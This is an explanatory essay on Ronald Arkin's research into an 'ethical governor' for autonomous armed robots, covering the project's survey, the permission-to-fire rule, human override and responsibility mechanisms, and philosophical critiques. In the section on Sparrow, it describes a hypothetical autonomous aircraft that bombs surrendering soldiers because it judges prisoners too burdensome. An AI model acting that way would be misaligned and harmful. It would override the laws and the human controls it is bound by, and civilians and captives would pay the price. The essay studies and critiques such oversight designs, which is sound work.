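# Ronald Arkin's 2007 report on embedding ethics in armed robots

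## What was the Army project, and why did Arkin think robots could behave better than soldiers?

In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 2007 technical report from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots that decide for themselves when to fire could one day follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He also sets out a software design intended to make them follow those laws. Arkin has worked at Georgia Tech since 1987 and directs its Mobile Robot Laboratory. According to his vita, he specializes in adding deliberate reasoning to robots that react directly to what they sense.

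The US Army Research Office, which funds basic science, backed a three-year project called "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment". The 2006 grant was $290,000, according to HistoryNet's interview with Arkin from the October 2007 issue of *Military History*. Arkin's 2009 final report to the Army, which has the same title as the project, shows that the funding covered three graduate students on half support, one undergraduate and a tenth of Arkin's own time.

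The project set out to survey soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the general public about robots using lethal force, and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. This "artificial conscience" would keep the robot's behaviour within the laws of war and the military's own rules. The survey closed in 2007, the year Arkin published the design. By 2009 the group had built prototype software to restrain a robot's fire and assign responsibility for it, and Arkin had collected the work in a book. He also had a personal motive, telling *Military History* that he bore some responsibility for a technology he had helped to create.

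*Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, an early paper from the project by Arkin and Moshkina, distinguishes two ways of using an armed robot. It can be an extension of the soldier, in which case a person makes every decision to kill and the usual rules about weapons apply. Or it can be an autonomous agent, in which case a person gives it a mission and the robot decides on the spot whether to use lethal force, without asking anyone. Arkin's design is for the autonomous robot.

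### The rules and the machine

The laws of war are the part of international law that regulates how wars are fought. The Geneva Conventions are the best-known example. Rules of engagement are narrower military directives on when, where and against whom troops may use force in a given operation, and they can be stricter than the law. For instance, a commander may forbid troops to fire on any building without approval, even where the law would allow it.

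Two legal duties matter most for Arkin's design. Discrimination is the duty to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and protected places. Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage sought. If an ammunition depot stands beside a school, the depot is a lawful target under discrimination, but the school is not. Under proportionality, attacking the depot is lawful only if the expected harm to people in the school is not excessive relative to the military advantage. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", so someone has to judge.

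Proportionality rests on an older moral doctrine, double effect, which concerns acts with a good result and a foreseen bad one. It allows an attack that will kill civilians if the attack is a legitimate act of war, the attacker aims only at the military result, the deaths are not a means to that result, and the result is worth the harm. The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought this was too lenient, because attackers could foresee civilian deaths, not want them, and still do nothing to prevent them. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he therefore demanded that attackers also try to reduce civilian harm, accepting some risk to themselves. Arkin adopts this demand as the Principle of Double Intention.

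Walzer's example comes from a First World War memoir. British soldiers clearing a village shouted a warning before throwing grenades into cellars, because civilians might be hiding there as well as Germans. Shouting lost them the element of surprise and could have got them killed. A robot could shout the warning without risking a soldier's life, and much of Arkin's case is based on that difference.

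The robot Arkin has in mind runs on a hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture, which joins a slow planning layer to fast behaviours that map sensing directly to action. The planner works from a map and a mission, and might take several seconds to choose a route. A behaviour responds immediately, for example by veering right when an obstacle appears on the left. A robot with only a planner reacts too late when its surroundings change, and one with only behaviours has little to direct it toward a destination, so the planner selects and arranges the behaviours, which then steer the robot from moment to moment. If the fast layer of an armed robot can fire a weapon, it can do so before the planner has assessed whether the shot is lawful, so the legal limits have to apply to that layer too.

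### What the survey found

In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Arkin and Lilia Moshkina, a graduate student on the project, describe an online survey that closed on 27 October 2007. They recruited roboticists most thoroughly, through a professional newsletter and magazine, conference handouts, newsgroups and the laboratory's website. To recruit others, they used online discussion groups, talks, notices to military groups at Georgia Tech, and press coverage in outlets such as *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*. They also wrote directly to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded.

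In all, 517 people responded, and 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Of those, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. The remaining 116 had none of these and represented the general public. Men made up 89% of the sample, 55% had grown up in the United States, and 86% had a positive or very positive attitude to robots.

Respondents rated a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot in several military roles. They also answered separate questions about taking human life in open warfare and in covert operations, each on home and on foreign territory. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed that each use was acceptable.

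| Use | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Taking human life, average of four situations | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Acceptance falls as control moves from the person to the machine, except in reconnaissance, where robots are about as acceptable as soldiers. Again averaged over the four situations, 56% disagreed or strongly disagreed with killing by an autonomous robot. The figure was 65% for covert operations on home territory.

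The wording of the question makes this result more awkward for Arkin. Moshkina and Arkin print it in a 2008 paper on the roboticists' answers, and it concerned killing "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". Most respondents therefore rejected a robot that was assumed to follow those laws already, which is what Arkin hoped his software would achieve. Some may have doubted the assumption, but others presumably object to a machine deciding to kill at all, and better compliance would not change their minds.

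Other answers gave the project more support. Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers, 32% wanted the same standards and 2% wanted lower ones. A majority of 59% supported a robot's right to refuse an order it judged unethical, while 25% opposed it. Moshkina and Arkin take this to mean that respondents cared more about ethical conduct than about human control. That conclusion seems too strong, because a person can want a robot to be able to refuse an atrocity and still want a human to approve every shot.

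Asked how robots would affect the starting of wars, 69% of Arkin's survey respondents expected it to become easier or much easier, and 5% expected it to become harder. Arkin's thesis is that robots would make civilians safer, but his respondents leaned the other way, with 67% seeing the risk to civilians as a significant concern about lethal robots and 53% seeing the saving of civilian lives as a significant benefit.

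The percentages cannot be taken as the opinion of any population. People chose to take part, mostly after seeing an advertisement in a place where someone interested in robots or war might look, and Moshkina and Arkin say that the sample does not fully represent the groups they wanted to survey. They trust the roboticists' answers more because they could reach so much of that community, though roboticists also chose whether to respond. Of the 87 people who gave incomplete answers, 43% stopped where the questions about using soldiers and robots in war began, which the researchers attribute to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the survey lost some of the people most likely to object.

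Comparisons within the sample are more reliable. The same people rated the soldier, the controlled robot and the autonomous robot, half of them in reverse order, so the makeup of the sample is unlikely to explain the fall in acceptance across the three. A self-selected sample can also show which objections exist and which uses divide people. But a survey of 430 volunteers is not enough to support the final report's suggestion that the military could use the results to determine "its most effective and appropriate usage" of such weapons.

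### The case for the robot

Arkin starts from the premise that autonomous weapons are coming whether or not anyone approves, which was reasonable in 2007. Moshkina and Arkin pointed to armed unmanned systems in place or on their way in Iraq and Afghanistan, on the Israeli-Palestinian border and in Korea's demilitarised zone, and they expected people to have less and less part in decisions to use force. On that premise, the useful question is how to make the weapons act ethically.

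Arkin's argument depends heavily on this premise. In the HistoryNet interview, he acknowledged that future treaties might restrict or even forbid autonomous systems on the battlefield, and he worried about a rush to deploy them. Someone who thinks a ban could hold can accept everything he says about conduct and still oppose building the robots. The survey's 69% also matters here, because total harm to civilians could still rise if robots commit fewer violations in each war but make wars easier to start.

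Arkin then argues that soldiers often fall short of ethical standards. He relies on a survey by the Army Surgeon General's mental health advisory team, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq from August to October 2006. It was the first survey in the series with questions about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and even fewer of the marines (38%) thought that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

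In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the acting Surgeon General, Gale Pollock, attributed the answers to anger at seeing friends killed and said that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a tenth of the sample reported acts, not just attitudes.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) breaks down the soldiers' 2006 answers: 13% had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily, and 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily. These are abuses, but neither is an unlawful killing, and Arkin's software governs lethal force. The answers about the rules of engagement are more relevant to his project. 11% of soldiers said that members of their unit modified the rules to accomplish a mission, and 6% said that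 members ignored them. Only 44% would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

Soldiers' conduct can also change. Warner and colleagues later tested a 60-to-90-minute training session in which officers and sergeants discussed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* with the soldiers they led. In one brigade in Iraq, 13.6% of 397 soldiers surveyed before the training reported unnecessary property damage, compared with 5.0% of 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, the two surveys took place at different points in a long deployment, and soldiers who had recently been taught ethics may have admitted to less. Even allowing for these limits, it looks as if an hour or so of discussion can raise the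 standard that a robot would have to beat.

### Six advantages, some firmer than others

Arkin's 2007 report contrasts the soldiers' record with six advantages that a robot might have. The most persuasive is that a robot has no need to preserve itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, move closer, or let the other side fire first. It could meet Walzer's demand to accept risk for the sake of civilians while risking only hardware. But designers and commanders could still choose to have a robot protect itself. Arkin and Moshkina describe the autonomous robot as using lethal force in support of a mission "or for the robot's own self-preservation". An army that has paid a great deal for a machine may want it to defend itself in this way.

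Arkin also predicts that robots will have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and that they will combine information from more sources, faster than a person can, before firing. These abilities would help most with identifying or locating an object, and less with judging what a fighter in ordinary clothes means to do.

Engineers can also build a robot without the anger, fear and frustration that cloud a soldier's judgment. Later evidence partly supports Arkin. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of unethical behaviour, which fits the idea that battle wears down restraint. But pity is also an emotion, and it sometimes stops soldiers from killing people the rules allow them to kill. Respondents to the project's survey seem to have felt this. Three-quarters opposed anger in a military robot, while 59% thought sympathy could be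 beneficial.

Robots also need not be prone to what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to the story they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. But robots may have failings of their own, and these could spread further. A recognition program that mistakes one kind of civilian vehicle for a military one will tend to repeat the mistake in every robot that runs it.

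The sixth advantage is that a robot serving in a unit with human soldiers could watch for violations by anyone and report them, and its presence might discourage some. This would be useful because few soldiers said they would report a comrade. But of the advantages, this one supports Arkin's conclusion the least, because a robot can record violations without a weapon or the authority to kill.

Arkin claims that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, but he never claims that they would behave perfectly. "I'm not talking 2008", he told *Military History*. This makes his claim easier to defend, since it could be true even if robots sometimes killed unlawfully. The evidence for it has to be comparative, ideally the rates of unlawful killing by soldiers and by robots on similar missions against similar opponents. The Surgeon General's survey gives a rough, self-reported picture of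 soldiers' misconduct, mostly short of killing. It shows that soldiers could behave better, but it contains no measurement of any robot.

Arkin was still working on how to make that measurement nearly twenty years later. His vita lists a May 2025 talk on evaluating the ethical performance of autonomous weapons and an April 2026 conference paper, written with Alan Wagner and others, on a framework for benchmarking the weapons' decisions.

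## How does the design decide whether a robot may fire?

Arkin's software tests every lethal action the robot's controller proposes, and the weapon can fire only if the action passes. He states the test in the notation of behaviour-based robotics, the subject of his 1998 textbook.

In this notation, a behaviour maps a stimulus to a response. A stimulus is a pair (p, λ). The perceptual class p is the kind of thing the robot has detected, such as a combatant or a hospital, and λ is the certainty of that classification. Each class also has a threshold, τ, which the military sets before the mission. If λ is below τ, the behaviour produces no response. Suppose τ for combatants is 0.95. A figure that the robot classifies as a combatant with a certainty of 0.8 then triggers no shot. (Arkin's 2007 report once calls λ a measure of uncertainty, but the threshold makes sense only if a higher λ means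 more certainty.)

Choosing the certainty threshold τ is an ethical decision. At a threshold of 0.95, even if the robot's certainties were accurate, one in twenty of the targets that only just reach it would be a mistake. Arkin leaves the value to be set for each mission.

Several behaviours can be active at once, and the controller combines their outputs into one overall response, ρ. Arkin sorts these responses into sets, using P (a capital Greek rho) for the whole collection:

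- P contains every overall response the robot can produce.
- P<sub>lethal</sub> contains the responses that use lethal force.
- P<sub>l-ethical</sub> contains the lethal responses that comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
- P<sub>permissible</sub> contains everything in P<sub>l-ethical</sub>, plus every nonlethal response.

The design must always keep the robot's response, ρ, within the set of permissible responses, P<sub>permissible</sub>. Since that set includes every nonlethal response by definition, the formalism restricts only lethal ones. For example, it would permit a robot to block a road and delay an ambulance.

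### The permission-to-fire rule

The constraint set, C, holds the machine-readable rules that determine which lethal responses are ethical. (The 2007 report also uses C for the function that combines behaviours.) Forbidding constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligating constraints come only from the rules of engagement, and an example is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". For a situation S<sub>i</sub>, the rule for permission to fire (PTF) is:

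PTF(S<sub>i</sub>) ⇔ [∀ c<sub>forbidden</sub> ∈ C : c<sub>forbidden</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>)] ∧ [∃ c<sub>obligate</sub> ∈ C : c<sub>obligate</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>)]

The robot may fire if and only if the shot complies with every forbidding constraint and at least one obligating constraint requires it.

The laws of war generally permit a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant, even a sleeping one, but they do not require it. Under the second condition, Arkin's robot may fire only if the shot is lawful and its mission requires it, so it may not shoot a sleeping enemy soldier who has nothing to do with its mission. Each killing must therefore serve a military purpose that a person wrote down beforehand. The robot also cannot decline a shot out of pity once an obligation applies and nothing blocks it.

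Arkin also bans lethal force by default. The robot may not fire unless an obligating constraint applies, so it should hold its fire in a situation nobody foresaw. This is a sensible way for the system to fail, and it means that the people who write the constraints can safely forget an obligation. Forgetting a prohibition could still be disastrous. An order to engage enemy convoys, for example, also covers a convoy parked on a dam. The default ban does not apply there, so the robot could fire unless someone has written a constraint that forbids attacks on dams.

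### Why Arkin chose logic

Arkin wanted to express the constraints in deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It suits the laws of war, which consist largely of duties and prohibitions. A utilitarian program would add up the good and bad consequences of each action and choose the action with the best total, which could mean deliberately killing a civilian if the military gain were large enough. Arkin rejected this as the basis of the design because noncombatants have rights that such a sum can override. He also rejected neural networks, which learn from examples, because they make it hard to find the reason for a particular decision. With explicit constraints, the software can show an operator which rule blocked a shot.

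The software uses utilitarian calculation only for proportionality, where it has to compare amounts of harm. It makes this comparison only after checking that no constraint forbids the shot.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) later chose a simpler logic, first-order predicate logic, which has no special operators for duty. They did so because the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. A ban on attacking hospitals is that clear, but a ban on "excessive" harm is much less so. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin still counts turning international agreements into rules a machine can use among the "daunting problems" ahead.

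### The ethical governor

The ethical governor applies the permission-to-fire rule. It sits between the controller and the actuators, the parts that move the robot and fire its weapons. Because it works on the controller's output, engineers could add it to an existing robot without rebuilding the controller. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine's speed within set limits, and his is meant to do the same for a robot's conduct.

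The published procedure runs as a loop:

1. The loop operates only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. The governor compares the certainty of the target's identification with the threshold. If it is too low, the robot does not fire.
3. The governor checks the forbidding constraints. If the shot would breach one, the governor blocks it, reports the problem and has the planner look for another course. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot instead notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
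4. The governor checks the obligating constraints. If none requires the shot, the robot continues its mission without firing.
5. If one does, the software looks for the way of attacking that does least harm to civilians, following the Principle of Double Intention.
6. The robot engages the target.

The software minimises civilian harm and then attacks, with no check between steps 5 and 6 on whether the remaining harm is excessive. If the least harmful way to destroy a truck would kill forty people in a market, the procedure as written goes ahead with the attack, which could easily be unlawful. Proportionality sometimes requires an army to give up an attack altogether, even if it has minimised the harm.

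The 2009 version of the governor repeats this loop but adds a separate routine for proportionality. The routine scores a target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and limits civilian harm accordingly. It accepts no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If every weapon and release position exceeds the limit or breaches a forbidding constraint, the routine returns a failure and the governor blocks the shot. Arkin and colleagues later added this check to the main loop, with an explicit instruction not to engage if the robot cannot achieve proportionality.

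The later governor can call off an attack unless the target is rated level 5, the top score. At that level, even the highest category of civilian harm is acceptable, so whoever assigns the score in effect removes the proportionality limit. The numbers were hypothetical, and a real system could use stricter ones, but someone would still have to choose them.

The comparison with Watt has also drawn criticism. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) calls it "dangerously misleading", partly because it overlooks a clash of interests that Watt's governor did not involve. The owner of a steam engine wanted it to run at a steady speed, and the governor served that purpose. An army wants to win, and the ethical governor will sometimes block a shot that the army would like to take. The army also writes the constraints, sets the thresholds and scores the targets.

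I think this objection is serious but not decisive. Armies already impose rules of engagement on themselves that are stricter than the law, sometimes to their military disadvantage. Arkin also requires two people to authorize any change to the constraints that encode the laws of war (two-key permission). But mission rules and target scores must change between operations, and an army under pressure could loosen those without changing the legal constraints.

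### Building restraint into each behaviour

The governor acts only after the controller has proposed a lethal action. Arkin's complementary idea, ethical behavioural control, is to design each behaviour so that it cannot produce an unethical lethal action. A behaviour for attacking vehicles, for instance, would contain the constraints that apply to vehicles and would never propose firing on an ambulance. The governor would then serve as a second check.

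Acts that are each acceptable can still be wrong together. For example, ten strikes on ten minor targets in the same district might each be expected to kill one civilian and each be within its limit. A commander who saw them as one operation might judge ten deaths excessive for what the operation achieved. Checking each behaviour separately cannot detect this problem, which Arkin leaves unsolved.

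Adding the governor does not solve this problem either. The prototype recomputes its evidence for each proposed response and estimates harm for a single weapon release, so it has no running total to compare with the value of the whole operation. The project also made less progress on ethical behavioural control than on its other ideas. Arkin's final report to the Army lists prototypes of the governor and of the components for responsibility and for adapting after violations, but none of ethical behavioural control.

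### Two scenarios from the 2007 report

Arkin illustrates the design with four scenarios. The best known comes from Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone photographed about 190 Taliban fighters standing in ranks at a funeral in a cemetery. US forces held their fire, and under Arkin's rule the robot would too. If it were completely certain that every man was a combatant, it would meet the threshold, and if its orders required it to attack such gatherings, the obligating constraint would also be satisfied. Permission to fire would still be false, because a forbidding constraint protects the cemetery. If the men later marched out along an open road, that constraint would no longer apply and the robot might be free to attack.

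Another scenario uses gun-camera video from an American Apache helicopter in Iraq. The crew fire on a group of men, see that one is wounded, and shoot him after an instruction to hit him. Arkin's robot could have permission to fire at the start, if the men were identifiable combatants and its orders required the attack. But the wounded man is now *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and the laws of war protect him as long as he commits no hostile act. The governor would block another shot and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner, even if the robot were instructed to finish him off, unless a commander formally overrode the system.

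Recognizing that a man is wounded and no longer fighting is harder for a machine than recognizing a cemetery. The robot would have to do it within seconds, whereas a cemetery can be marked on a map in advance.

The third scenario places a sentry robot in Korea's demilitarised zone. The fourth concerns a sniper in a city.

### The 2009 prototype

Arkin built a working version of the governor with Patrick Ulam, a graduate student, and Brittany Duncan, an undergraduate. They tested it in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The simulated robot was a fixed-wing unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. Its mission was to find and attack enemy forces inside two designated kill zones. The team set the aircraft's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could stop an attack.

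In one test the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, as in the Afghan case. The software turned the incoming data into simple statements that the target was identified, inside a kill zone and near a cultural landmark. It then checked these against a forbidding constraint that applies whenever an identified target is near a cultural landmark. The constraint applied, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

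The team's code for this constraint differs considerably from the law it implements. The legal text attached to it prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the code is stricter and prohibits attacks on anything near such property. The code also leaves out the law's exceptions, under which cultural property can lose protection if a party uses it for military purposes. Erring on the side of restraint fits the project's spirit, but an enemy who learned of the rule could shelter beside monuments.

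In the other, harder published test, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital on its west side, with a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. An obligating constraint required an attack on the convoy. The software searched for a point at which to release a bomb without damaging the hospital or the apartment building. It found one, but the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. With the target's necessity at level 2, the governor treated this harm as acceptable and allowed the attack.

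This probably does not satisfy the Principle of Double Intention. The routine starts with the most effective weapon and finds the release position that does the least harm. If that harm is within the limit, it stops without trying a smaller weapon. In the prototype's invented figures, a bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could harm them up to 20 feet away. If each shot were independent, all four missiles together would have had about a 59% chance of success, probably with much less danger to the taxi. A commander might still reasonably prefer the bomb, but the routine never weighs a lower chance of success against the lives in the taxi, as Walzer's demand would require.

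Both tests ended as the designers intended. They show that software can apply explicit rules to a proposed attack and either block it for a stated reason or change how the robot carries it out. This went further than the 2007 report, which had only described the procedure. However, the simulation supplied the most important facts. It labeled the soldiers as confidently identified enemies and the hospital as a hospital, and the software calculated harm from made-up weapon data.

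The tests therefore did not measure an error rate or compare the robot with soldiers facing the same choices. Arkin and colleagues present only a feasibility test and accept that the technology of the time could not identify targets this accurately in most situations. They could still have tested more in the simulator by having it mislabel some civilians as combatants, running the mission many times at different values of τ, and counting the unlawful shots the governor failed to block.

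## Who answers when the robot errs or a commander overrules it?

An ethical governor could still fail to block an unlawful shot. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for an unlawful killing by a weapon that chooses its own targets, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow's premise is that an army can fight justly only if someone is answerable for the people it kills, especially civilians. An army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin" and leaves courts with nobody to prosecute. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft identifies them correctly, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

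The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. Even if they did not, a machine that learns from experience will make choices they did not foresee, and Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer is more natural, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But an artillery officer picks the target, and the more freely a weapon picks its own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the result. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and Sparrow does not believe machines ever will in the relevant way. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

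Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), had already described a similar problem for learning machines in general. He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing how it will behave, so whoever switches it on takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so no manual can describe in advance how it will behave. One of his examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, where nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

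### Arkin's reply

Arkin agrees with Sparrow that the robot cannot be responsible. But in the project's survey, according to Arkin's final report, 40% of respondents held an autonomous robot responsible for its lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent, though they blamed robots less than any other party. Arkin would have the software make particular people accept responsibility before the robot leaves on a mission.

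In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan divide this responsibility among the people who authorize the mission, write the rules of engagement, translate those rules into code, or override the system. Only military personnel may be in charge of the robot, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

One reply to Sparrow is that cruise missiles and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, already use lethal force with some autonomy, and people do not generally consider them unethical. This precedent does little to answer Sparrow, who accepts that existing weapons resemble artillery and objects to later ones that would make more of the decision themselves.

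Arkin's better answer rests on a distinction that Matthias himself draws. People can read and correct a program's explicit rules, but they have to infer a neural network's knowledge from its behaviour. Arkin had already ruled out neural networks for the ethical components. Only one of those components, the ethical adaptor, changes with experience. It changes explicit constraints, the operator sees each change before the next mission, and none of these changes takes effect during a mission. Arkin and colleagues argue that if people can read the robot's rules in advance, responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it.

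### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is the component that obtains this acceptance. In the design, it takes the operator through four steps before a mission:

1. The operator confirms having trained on autonomous lethal systems and understanding the forbidding constraints. The advisor checks the date of the training and presents any prohibitions that have changed since.
2. The operator reads the obligating constraints and ticks a box to accept each one. The accompanying text has to explain why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot will identify its targets and how it will keep its response proportionate.
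3. The advisor retrieves similar past missions, by people or robots, along with expert ethicists' opinions of them. The operator confirms having read these.
4. The operator gives final authorization and accepts responsibility for sending the robot.

The second step matters most because, under the permission-to-fire rule, the robot cannot shoot unless an obligating constraint requires it. Each box the operator ticks therefore adds a separate reason for which the robot may kill.

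Arkin, Wagner and Duncan built part of the advisor in MissionLab. The user enters a name, a military identification number and a training date, and a server standing in for the US military's data network checks them. The user then picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The advisor shows the obligations one at a time, each followed by related cases from the news with the relevant laws of war, and then shows any new prohibitions. Finally, the user types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the ethical governor.

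An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user on two missions, based on the Taliban funeral and the Apache video. For the funeral mission, the advisor showed the user both that the mission required firing on the enemy and that the law prohibited firing near cultural property. For the Apache mission, it showed the duties owed to prisoners.

This showed that the right text reached the screen, but not whether a real operator would read it, understand it or act differently because of it. Arkin and colleagues said they were running experiments on whether advised users followed the law more closely, but Arkin's final report that September contains no results from them. The question matters because an operator with an urgent mission and twenty boxes to tick may accept the text without reading it, as people routinely do with software licences. The record would look just like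 that of an operator who had studied every line.

### Overriding the governor

The advisor also handles overrides, in which people reverse the governor's decision. The software combines the two with an exclusive-or (⊕), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

PTF<sub>final</sub> = PTF<sub>governor</sub> ⊕ override

This gives four cases:

| Governor's permission to fire | Operator's override | Result |
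|---|---|---|
| False | No | The robot cannot fire |
| False | Yes | The robot can fire despite the governor |
| True | No | The robot can fire |
| True | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

A single operator can stop a permitted attack at once from the console, without first reading an explanation. Allowing a blocked attack is deliberately harder. The operator must first read an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate and tick off each constraint. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must then send separate coded messages in the correct order, neither of them from the robot's launching platform. The software reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. From that point, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it are responsible for what it does.

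Arkin includes the option to override a prohibition because of Walzer, who allows a commander or statesman to break the laws of war only when facing an "imminent catastrophe" and only if they accept the guilt. The robot is supposed to follow the law whatever the consequences, so only people can make the exception. But Arkin and colleagues also write that using the override is "generally not recommended" and that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system could err only by failing to fire.

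The case for leaving out the override seems stronger, though not conclusive. A commander facing a real catastrophe will usually have other weapons, and an army that has the override can also use it in far less serious situations.

The Apache case also suggests that requiring two people is a weak safeguard. One person told the pilot to kill the wounded man and the pilot did it, so two people had already agreed. The warning on the screen or the report to the authorities would have been more likely than the two-person requirement to make either of them hesitate.

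The exclusive-or also has a flaw, because it reverses the governor's decision whatever that decision is. Suppose an operator cancels a permitted attack on a truck, and the truck then parks beside a hospital. The governor withdraws its permission. If the operator's override is still on, the formula reverses this decision too, and the robot can fire. The two-person check might catch the error. Engineers could avoid the problem with two separate controls, one that can only stop fire and another that can only permit it.

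### The ethical adaptor

The ethical adaptor is meant to deal with harm the robot has already done. After a mission, a review of what went wrong can add prohibitions to the constraint set. During a mission, the adaptor keeps a running score that Arkin calls guilt, though the robot does not feel anything. In both cases, the adaptor may only tighten the restrictions on the robot.

The score rises when operators or other friendly personnel criticize the robot's conduct, or when the robot finds that an attack did more damage than it had predicted. Once the score passes a limit, the rule is:

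IF V<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub> THEN P<sub>l-ethical</sub> = ∅

Here V<sub>guilt</sub> is the current score and Max<sub>guilt</sub> is the limit. The set of ethical lethal responses becomes empty, so the robot may not use lethal force again until people review the mission. It can stay in the field for unarmed work such as reconnaissance. An operator can override this restriction too, but must accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

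Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a working prototype. To calculate the score, they adapted a psychological model that estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

β measures the harm, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. The prototype also disables weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive, whereas the 2007 design had a single limit for all of them.

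In one simulation, which Arkin and colleagues describe in their 2012 paper, an unmanned helicopter patrols two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. All the numbers are invented. The limit is 100 and the mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm, but kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Each death counts for 1 point. Exceeding the permitted level of casualties by one step adds 50, and doing the same for damage to buildings adds 25. The threshold θ plays no part in this calculation:

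0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

This is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires, again kills more noncombatants than it predicted, and reaches 100, which shuts down all its weapons.

The weights are placeholders, but much depends on who sets them. Twenty civilian deaths, all within the permitted level, would add at most 15 points on the same mission, while a single friendly casualty has infinite weight and immediately disables every weapon. This disparity is hard to reconcile with Walzer's demand that soldiers accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians.

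A higher rating for military necessity also weakens the adaptor in two ways. It raises the amount of harm that counts as permitted, and it lowers the multiplier a, so 77 points of harm would add 77 to the score on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance.

*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the technology-ethics institute IEET, raises a more basic objection: the adaptor acts only after the robot has done something terrible. Arkin and colleagues respond that a robot able to lay down its arms after an unexpected result is better than one that cannot. Their response is fair but limited, because the adaptor can prevent a third bad strike but not the first.

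The simulations showed that the score rose and the weapons shut down as designed, but they did not measure how much harm the adaptor would prevent. The group had not built the after-action review, the part that would revise the rules for the next mission based on mistakes in the last one.

### Does accepting responsibility make the blame fair?

The advisor would record who had accepted responsibility, which could help investigators. But Sparrow never denied that an army could name someone. He considered holding the commanding officer responsible for the robot and rejected the idea because the officer might then be punished for something he could not control. The advisor does not meet that objection, because typing a name into a box gives the officer no more control over the robot.

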